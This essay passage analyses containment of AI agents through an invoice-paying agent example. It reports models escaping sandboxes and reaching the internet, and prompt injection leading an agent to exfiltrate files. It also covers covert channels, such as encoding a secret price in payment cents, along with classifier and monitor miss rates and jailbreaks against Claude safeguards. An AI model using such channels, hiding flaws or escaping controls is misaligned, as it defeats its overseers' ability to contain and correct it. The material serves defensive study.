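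| The bookkeeper reads the log every day | 10,000 euros |
| The limit per payment falls to 100 euros | 15,000 euros |
| The bookkeeper overlooks the problem once | 60,000 euros |
| A better-aligned model replaces the old one | 30,000 euros |

Better alignment helps the company by lowering *p*, the chance that the agent goes wrong in a given three-day period. It does not change *L*, the cap of 30,000 euros on the loss. The expected loss is at most *p* × *L*, so if *p* is one in 1,000, it is at most 30 euros per period. A model that goes wrong a tenth as often lowers that limit to 3 euros. Anthropic divides the risk of its own agents in the same way and reports that training has lowered the chance of failure while wider access has raised the possible damage.

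The company can calculate *L* but can only estimate *p*, so the cap is especially useful when the company knows little about the model. The cap limits only payments, not other harm the agent might do through actions the gate permits.

### A thousand copies

Suppose a software vendor sells the same agent, with the same limits, to 1,000 companies. Their combined losses are capped at 1,000 × 30,000 euros, or 30 million euros. The cap is the same whether or not the failures are related, but the chance of losing anything close to it depends almost entirely on whether the copies fail independently.

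Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a three-day period. If the copies fail independently, one fails per period on average, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same period is about one in nine million. If they always fail together, there is a one in 1,000 chance each period of losing the whole 30 million euros. The expected loss is at most 30,000 euros per period in both cases, so an average would hide the difference.

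Copies of a model are likely to fail together. They have the same weights, so the same input gives them the same probabilities for what to output next. An attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works on one copy can put it in invoices to all 1,000 companies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the wider problem "monoculture collapse" and warns that it undermines any plan to have several agents back each other up.

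Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly the errors of copies coincide. Groups of agents running the same small model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, was about 0.7, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

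*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula gives about 1.4 for both 10 and 1,000 agents, because its value can never exceed 1/ρ. In the experiments, accuracy did not improve between 5 and 40 agents.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, a common alignment method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one family of models with 8 billion weights, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Alignment training could therefore make each copy less likely to fail but make the remaining failures more likely to coincide. The experiment used quiz questions designed around common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not carry over to payments.

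Using different models helps, but their errors are still correlated. In the same study, the correlation across four model families was about 0.4, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. More capable models may offer even less diversity. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weak models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models' errors were more correlated.

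In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found similar correlations in software. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program and made many of the same mistakes. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Majority voting among three versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131. The invoice company could similarly require two different models to agree on each payment, which would lower the chance of a loss but leave the cap at 30,000 euros.

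Shared failures matter most to whoever bears the combined loss. In *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Tom's Hardware quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars caused by one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a single upstream failure.

The vendor could lower the combined cap by sending all payments through a shared gate with its own limit. If the 1,000 companies together normally pay 1.5 million euros a day, a shared limit of 2 million a day would leave room for ordinary business and reduce the three-day cap from 30 million to 6 million. But the limit would also block legitimate payments on an unusually busy day, and a fault in the gate could stop payments at all 1,000 companies.

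## Does every effect pass through the gate?

The limit of 30,000 euros on the small-bills agent covers only what passes through the gate, so it leaves out any harm the agent can do by another route. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked whether anyone could block every other route. A customer runs a stranger's program on confidential data that the program needs to do its job, and the confinement problem is to stop the program from passing that data to its author. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

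Some leaks are easy to foresee. The program could save the data in a file its author can read, or send the author a message. Other leaks use things nobody meant for communication. The program could encode data in the amount of the customer's bill, since the author gets a copy. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and reading from the disk, and a second program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels. They may be very slow, but with a suitable code they carry the message reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

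The invoice agent could do something similar. Suppose it has read a confidential contract price of 847,250 euros and a hidden instruction to reveal that price to an approved supplier. If the agent chooses the amounts, it can encode the price by paying the supplier three small bills ending in 84, 72 and 50 cents. The gate allows all three because they are within the limits.

Lampson's rule of total isolation would solve the problem by forbidding the program to call any other program. The rule would have to forbid requests to the operating system too, because even an innocent-looking one can carry a signal, so Lampson considered it impractical. The alternative is to find and block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

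The second premise of the blast-radius argument can therefore fail if an effect takes a path nobody listed, if a permitted path allows more than its author realised, or if the gate or something beneath it has a flaw. Anthropic has published examples of each from its own products.

### Paths that nobody listed

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in the program. In three cases, code could run before the user had agreed, because the program acted on material from the folder while it was starting up. The check itself worked, but in Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke it. The fix was to wait for the user's answer before acting on such material.

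Paths into an agent are as easy to overlook as paths out. After the exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's passwords, staff posted the malicious prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat, so posting the prompt there had opened a new path to them. Staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

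A sandbox can reveal information to the agent inside it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform in April 2026. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research, despite countermeasures. The agent did not escape by doing this, but it matters for testing because a model may behave differently if it knows who is testing it.

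Memory lets information pass from one session to the next. Lampson required a confined program to have none, because a program with memory can collect data now and release it later. But Anthropic notes that a growing share of what its agents read persists between sessions, in notes, working folders and the files of scheduled tasks. A malicious instruction that gets into any of these returns every time the agent starts, even if the original document is gone.

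### Permitted paths that allow too much

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. A network filter lets this machine contact only approved addresses. One of them belongs to an Anthropic service that the product needs, but that service also stores files for other customers. An outside party showed that a document with hidden instructions could lead Claude to send a user's files to somebody else's account there. The filter let the files through because the address was approved.

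Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as permission to use every function an agent can reach at that address. The repaired filter also checks that a request belongs to the user's own session.

The invoice company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it blocks all network traffic from its agent except to the bank's website. The access matrix has one entry for payments, but the website may also let customers raise their limits, add payees and write messages to the bank. Approving the address for payments would allow these other actions too. To match the matrix, the gate has to check the function and the account as well as the address.

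An approval can also become wrong if the tool changes. Engineers can read the code of a tool that runs on the company's own computers and keep it at a fixed version, but a tool that runs on another firm's server can change at any time after they approve it.

### Flaws in the gate and beneath it

Anthropic had written the Cowork filter itself. The standard parts of its sandboxes held across all its products. These include the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines and keeps them apart; seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts the requests a program can make to the operating system; and gVisor, which handles many of those requests itself so that the program has less contact with the real system. Well-resourced attackers had been trying to break such software since long before anyone used it to contain AI agents, but the new filter had no such history.

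This record supports building containment from standard parts wherever possible instead of writing it oneself. It is weaker evidence that those parts have no flaws, because one company's list of incidents includes only the failures somebody noticed, and Lampson's point was that people tend not to notice leaks.

Sometimes a person is part of the gate. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Security engineers call this approval fatigue. The 93% figure does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic does not report the share of harmful requests that users approved, which would be a better measure. Still, users who have good reason to approve almost every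 request are unlikely to read the rest closely.

Anthropic responded with a sandbox in which the agent can read files and change those in its working folder without asking, but has no network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%, so the hard limit made the product more convenient as well as safer. The company also added an automatic mode, in which a classifier decides on requests instead of the user. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic therefore treats it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

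### OpenAI's response to an escape

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls designed so that compromising a single program or service would not be enough to open a path to the internet.

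The company set out its fuller policy that November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives the details. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet connection. Three barriers surround each job: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary around the whole group of computers. OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to breach them. It also monitors everything the advanced models do in research, and if a model reaches the internet, its job stops automatically.

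Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then stops the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if this system goes down, which follows the old principle of refusing by default.

In September, before the company described this system, its staff took two and a half hours to shut down an agent that had got online during training, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The new figure of 35 seconds is not directly comparable, because it counts only from the moment somebody decides to stop the job. In September, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, so most of the 2.5 hours passed after the check began. Automatic stopping removes the wait for a person's decision for the events it recognises, although even an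 immediate halt cannot recover data that has already left. For other serious alerts, the rules OpenAI published in August give staff up to 30 minutes to establish a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI concluded that isolation alone cannot hold highly capable models. It also wrote that alignment alone is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm during research. Its policy is therefore to keep checking the second premise, and to use monitoring in case it turns out to be false.

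### What weakens as models improve

A correct proof that a gate follows its policy remains correct when a better model arrives. But Moon and Varshney's containment theorem also assumes that no effect goes around the gate. That assumption depends on operating systems, hypervisors, hardware and people, and for most of these nobody has a proof. Engineers trust them because they have withstood attacks so far. Those attacks came mostly from human experts with limited time, so they are weaker evidence of how well these defenses would withstand a more capable model.

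In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Their cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A company network offers an attacker many more openings than a well-made sandbox does, so the result does not mean that any particular sandbox would fail.

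It does fit a fast trend. The institute measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on the time human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes its February 2026 estimate that this length, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and later models exceeded the trend again. A security review that was adequate when engineers approved a sandbox may therefore be out of date a year later, even if nobody has changed the code.

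Persistence matters along with skill. Suppose each attempt to get out had a one in 10,000 chance of success, independent of the others. A single attempt would almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, because a sandbox either has a flaw the model can find or doesn't. Even so, a model that makes more attempts searches more thoroughly for a flaw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models built for long tasks are persistent, which gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

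Adding barriers helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 times would both fail once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But a model skilled enough to get through one is more likely than average to get through the other, and a new, stronger model is more likely to get through both. Barriers of different kinds, such as a hypervisor and an unplugged cable, are less likely to share a weakness.

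Better models also help defenders, so attackers may not always gain more from progress. Engineers can have a model attack the containment before they rely on it, then repair the flaws it finds so that later models cannot use them. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. But choosing the tester is difficult. The model most likely to find a remaining flaw may be the one the engineers want to contain, and if its aims are bad, it could hide the flaw. An older model that they trust more might not find it.

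### The price of closing paths

The surest response is to remove a connection instead of filtering it, because a filter has to recognise every harmful request. Anthropic's chat service comes close to this. It runs Claude's code in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files, and discards the container's files after the session. This limits both the damage the agent can do and the work it can be given. Developers also need to check that the connection is gone, since the September agent got online from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

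Where a connection has to stay, a narrower interface reduces what can pass through it. In one version of this, which Lampson called masking, the customer rather than the program decides what goes into the channel. The invoice company can do this by having the gate take the supplier and the amount from the purchase order. The agent then decides only whether to pay, so it can no longer encode a message in the cents. If the gate also makes all payments on Fridays, their timing reveals very little. The agent can still send one bit per order by paying or not paying, so it would need 20 orders to reveal the six-digit contract price that previously took three payments. Lampson accepted this kind of compromise because limiting a channel's capacity is easier than closing it. The drawback for the company is that a person has to handle every bill without a purchase order.

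The remaining reply is verified code, which tries to turn the unproved layers into proved ones. Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an early response to Lampson, presented a way to prove that an operating system keeps programs from writing information into storage against a stated policy. Timing-based covert channels needed separate treatment, and closing them seemed to slow the machine unreasonably. Proof is most practical for small programs that seldom change, but an ordinary operating system is large and changes often. A company can verify its gate and keep the software beneath it small and well tested, but the complete system will still depend partly on judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls comprehensive, evidence-based safety arguments a long-term goal and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear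 power.

Isolation also has drawbacks that are easy to miss at the design stage. The virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also shuts out the customer's security software, so administrators can collect event logs afterwards but cannot watch the agent live. An early version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, which made the product unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside, a change it judged to have little effect on security. At OpenAI, the stricter rules for research caused what the company called "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

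The biggest drawback of containment is that it closes many of the paths that useful work requires. When OpenAI's employees begin to use a new model for their ordinary jobs, it leaves the isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, and then relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

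## Harm done by permitted actions

A company that lets its agent use e-mail, chat and shared files also has to consider the harm the agent could do through actions the gate permits. The third premise of the blast-radius argument was that the gate's policy excludes the serious harms. A gate can check the form of an action, such as the payee, the amount or the file name, but harm often depends on the action's purpose or on whether a statement is true. The payee and amount on an invoice, for example, don't show whether the goods arrived.

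*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that may not pay any recipient more than a set total per day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or e-mail personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A gate can enforce the first two rules exactly, by adding and comparing. Enforcing the third requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and those judgements will sometimes be wrong. Moon and Varshney's containment theorem does not cover judgements of this kind, including those about truthfulness, deception or manipulation, and they call a verified gate "not a complete safety solution".

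### False advice

Suppose the accounts clerk asks the agent whether the company still has a contract with supplier 312. The agent falsely answers that the contract has ended. The clerk withdraws a payment, and the supplier stops delivering. The agent needed only permission to answer questions, because the clerk acted on the answer.

The clerk may not notice that the answer is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed public policy with an AI or a human. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's impression that the partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The clerk probably knows more about the company's suppliers than those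 listeners knew about policy, but people tend to ask for advice on things they don't know.

The gate can limit who receives the advice, for example by letting the agent answer staff but not customers. It can delay any payment cancellation by a day. It can also require the agent to quote a company document, and then check that the quotation appears there word for word. That would stop invented quotations, but an accurate quotation from an out-of-date contract would pass. Somebody has to check the current contract to catch this. Otherwise the company depends on a model that aims for correct answers and flags uncertain ones.

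### Persuasion

An agent can also change somebody's mind without saying anything false. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades people in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic instead.

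The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

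Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A gate can enforce both limits without interpreting the text, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. A word limit also doesn't make the AI's claims more accurate. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did.

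Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Other survey experiments find that AI is persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in such experiments, researchers arrange for the message to reach its audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

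In one experiment, 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation, and the other had a non-political conversation.

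| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift on the attitude scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words in the argument | 54 per conversation | 212 |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

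The one-point shift is statistically compatible with no change in votes, though there was a small effect on the finer attitude scale. Even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics, the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations and never with 40% of the group. Some participants' habits gave it more than twice as many chances as others' did, but their views did not seem to move any further. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

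The results are consistent in that both studies found a large effect from an open conversation, but they differ on how often people will encounter one. For political opinion, the field experiment is the better guide to ordinary use, although its chatbot was deliberately restrained and not trained to persuade. The finance manager, however, is already talking about a payment whenever she discusses it with the agent, so the opening that was rare in the experiment occurs every time. Neither study tested approvals of this kind, but the open conversation looks like the closer comparison.

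A gate can limit how many people an agent writes to, how much it writes and whether it may start a conversation. It could also label every message as AI-generated, but this would probably achieve little. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels.

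Counting words or recipients cannot distinguish honest advocacy from manipulation. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. The auditors must be outsiders because, in the scenario the experiment imitates, the company that runs the chatbot is doing the persuading and also decides what the chatbot is allowed to do.

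### Flawed work

An agent that sorts 10,000 old invoices into tax categories needs permission to write one draft file. Access control can preserve the previous version of the file and stop the agent from submitting the tax return, but it cannot check whether each invoice is in the right category.

An accountant could check a random sample. If one invoice in 100 is in the wrong category, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an error. If the agent has miscategorized only one large invoice, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it. Random checks are therefore good at detecting carelessness but likely to miss a few deliberate errors. The accountant can improve her chances by checking all the largest invoices and sampling the rest. A program can also confirm that the totals match the bank statements, but this won't reveal an invoice moved to the wrong category, because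 the overall total stays the same.

The work also becomes harder to undo over time. The company can restore the old file in seconds, but it may already have paid the wrong tax and used the same categories for the next year's budget.

Checking gets harder as the work gets more complex. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that takes many complex actions in a field its overseers barely understand. This is also a problem for alignment, because developers train models by rewarding work they judge to be good. If they reward work that only looks good, they may teach the model to cheat. Carlsmith adds that nobody knows exactly which training mistakes lead to which dangerous behaviour, and that a model that cheats on its tasks would not necessarily try to seize power.

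### Steps that are harmless alone

The invoice company sends every bill above 5,000 euros to the finance manager. A dishonest supplier could avoid her by splitting a false bill for 12,000 euros into three bills for 4,000 each. The agent would pay all three on the same day, since the total is below the daily limit of 20,000.

The company can block the second payment by adding a second limit of, say, 6,000 euros a week for each supplier. Ray proves that a gate can enforce such rules exactly if it can keep the necessary counts and detect a violation at the step that causes it.

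However, the gate counts only what someone has configured it to count. If one person owns two approved suppliers, a limit per supplier lets that person receive twice as much. The company could count payments by owner instead, but then the owner could spread the bills over several weeks. Each new limit also blocks some honest business, because a supplier that really made three deliveries produces the same pattern of payments as one that did not.

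Some harmful plans contain no step that a limit on the number of actions would catch. An agent might look up when the finance manager is on holiday, schedule a doubtful payment for that week and file the notice in a folder that her deputy never opens. Each step is ordinary office work. An agent with good aims would not make such a plan. If an agent does make one, the payment limits still cap the loss, but somebody has to look at the steps together and ask what they are for in order to stop it.

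Ray also warns against judging a new rule by old records, because they show what the agent did when nothing blocked it. Once blocked, it may try something else. A supplier limit that would have stopped every split bill last year might lead the agent to pay through another supplier this year. The company has to test the rule on the agent while it is running.

### Can a program recognise harm?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no program could replace all these partial rules by recognising harm perfectly in every case. They imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which reports whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), allows the program to run if and only if Harm reports that it is safe.

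Their proof rests on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program *T* and input *I*, which of these will happen. The proof shows that a perfect Harm function would provide such a method:

1. Assume that Harm always finishes and always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world so that this part can hurt nobody. It then runs HarmHumans, a routine that does hurt people.
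3. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when *T* finishes.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* finishes.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

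*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, objects that the proof concerns a method for checking arbitrary programs. Engineers want to check particular programs, which they can write to be easy to check. People have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey pessimistic about confinement, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. An agent with command-line access does run whatever programs it writes, so the proof is more relevant to such agents than CSER's reply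 suggests.

A further reply works even for those agents. Control has to allow a program *if and only if* it is harmless. Safety requires only the "only if" part. The "if" part means that the gate must never refuse a harmless program, and Turing's proof does not rule out a gate that drops this requirement. Such a gate could allow only programs built from a short list of operations that are harmless in any combination. HarmHumans is not on the list, so the gate refuses HaltHarm whether or not *T* ever finishes. If *T* runs forever, the refusal is a mistake, but a safe one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions remain possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. Their theorem is consistent with all of those errors being unnecessary refusals.

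The proof also makes the harm easy to identify by putting it in a routine called HarmHumans. False advice contains no such routine. It uses the same words and sentences as good advice, so a list of permitted operations cannot separate the two, and this is a greater obstacle for gates than the halting problem.

For such cases, Ray describes a trade-off between missing violations and wrongly blocking actions. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 e-mails a day, of which ten contain personal data. On a lenient setting, a classifier might miss two of those ten and block ten harmless messages a day. On a strict setting, it might miss only one leak every ten days but block 300 harmless messages a day. For any given miss rate, no combination of classifiers using the same information can reduce the false-alarm rate below a certain minimum.

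More information can improve the trade-off. A bill does not show whether the goods arrived, but the invoice gate could compare it with the warehouse's record of deliveries. Gates are good at comparing records, but this check works only if the agent cannot write to the warehouse record. For most advice, there is no such record to check against.

Computability theory also limits attempts to verify alignment. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer alignment to containment. The paper recommends building models from operations already proved safe and ensuring that the models always stop.

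### Which should come first

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wants the industry to put safety and containment before full alignment, LatestLY reported in January 2026. According to another news report, *Microsoft AI CEO*, the reasoning is that working on alignment without robust containment means doing things in the wrong order. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how people could contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He proposes AI for particular fields such as medicine and energy, with real restrictions on its autonomy.

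The main argument for this order, as for the spending cap, is that permissions still limit a system when its training fails. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) compares alignment to education, which reduces crime but doesn't eliminate it. Cheng expects alignment to become less reliable as models improve, because a more intelligent system can learn to appear aligned.

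Cheng's wider thesis, however, is that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that human-readable rules cannot capture. If Cheng is right, a gate made of such rules cannot judge the work people most want these models to do. The evidence is the failure of expert systems, programs from the 1980s that applied rules written by specialists. That failure shows that nobody managed to write adequate rules, but such rules may still exist.

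The main argument of the opposing case is that a system useful enough to matter must be trusted with actions that no gate can evaluate. Suleyman's own example of medicine illustrates this. According to the essay, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. Such a system needs no bank account or command line, so containment can remove many risks without making it much less useful. But its main output is advice, and a doctor who would have missed the right diagnosis is also badly placed to notice a wrong one. A gate that blocked every diagnosis the doctor could not confirm would block the most useful ones.

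Once an AI has an option that would lead to catastrophe, safety depends on the AI rejecting it. Carlsmith explains that relying on a model's values in this way is uncomfortable because developers cannot test it directly. A failed test could be the catastrophe, so they have to train and test the model in safe situations and predict how it will behave in dangerous ones. As models improve, fewer situations are safe for testing. With a sufficiently manipulative AI, even a long conversation might be too dangerous. Carlsmith still thinks trust is possible, since people can be confident that a close friend would not kill them even if the friend has never had the chance.

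People on both sides make large concessions. Suleyman told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were both "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. According to the essay, nobody Suleyman has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety. Moon and Varshney want companies to combine verified gates with alignment training and sandboxes. Carlsmith describes his approach to shaping an AI's motives as a breakdown of the problem and not a solution. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. But in the interview that Reed (2026) summarises, he finds no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI goes from human-level to far more capable.

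The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much valuable work fits inside limits that a gate can check. There is a good case for building containment first, since it is quicker to build and lets developers study a model more safely, but this does not justify delaying alignment research until containment is finished. The invoice company can start with a read-only agent, then allow small payments under a cap. If it later lets the agent advise customers about their contracts, then from the first conversation it will depend on the model's training, however good the gate is.

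## Giving different users different capabilities

A developer cannot check every piece of advice its model gives, but as long as it runs the model on its own servers, it can decide which users may ask for which kinds of advice. For example, it could let the model help with breaking into computer networks when the user is a firm that tests banks' defences, but not when the user is an accounts clerk, who doesn't need that help. An access matrix like the invoice company's can record these permissions, with customers as the rows and capabilities, instead of files, as the columns. The developer can enforce the matrix outside the model, by checking each request, or inside it, by changing which weights the model uses.

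### One model under two names

Anthropic uses controls around the model to enforce which users get which capabilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to everybody. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

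Fable's safeguards include classifiers that flag requests in the sensitive fields. In most of Anthropic's applications, a weaker model answers the flagged requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet therefore gets much the same service from Fable as from Mythos.

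Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who may do more security work, and with how many colleagues:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Most users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval needed | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | Anybody | No limit |
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
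| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individual applicants show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration number, and for Red Team Access they also need evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. All the tiers forbid extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and none relaxes the biology safeguards. This is least privilege applied to capabilities, since a penetration tester doesn't need help with virology, just as the invoice agent doesn't need the power to change bank details.

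However, the capability is in the weights that serve every Fable customer, and anyone who gets a request past the classifiers can use it. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. Anthropic still thought it was probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely. Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower technique. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier Anthropic added in response stops this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

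### Trusted users and borrowed accounts

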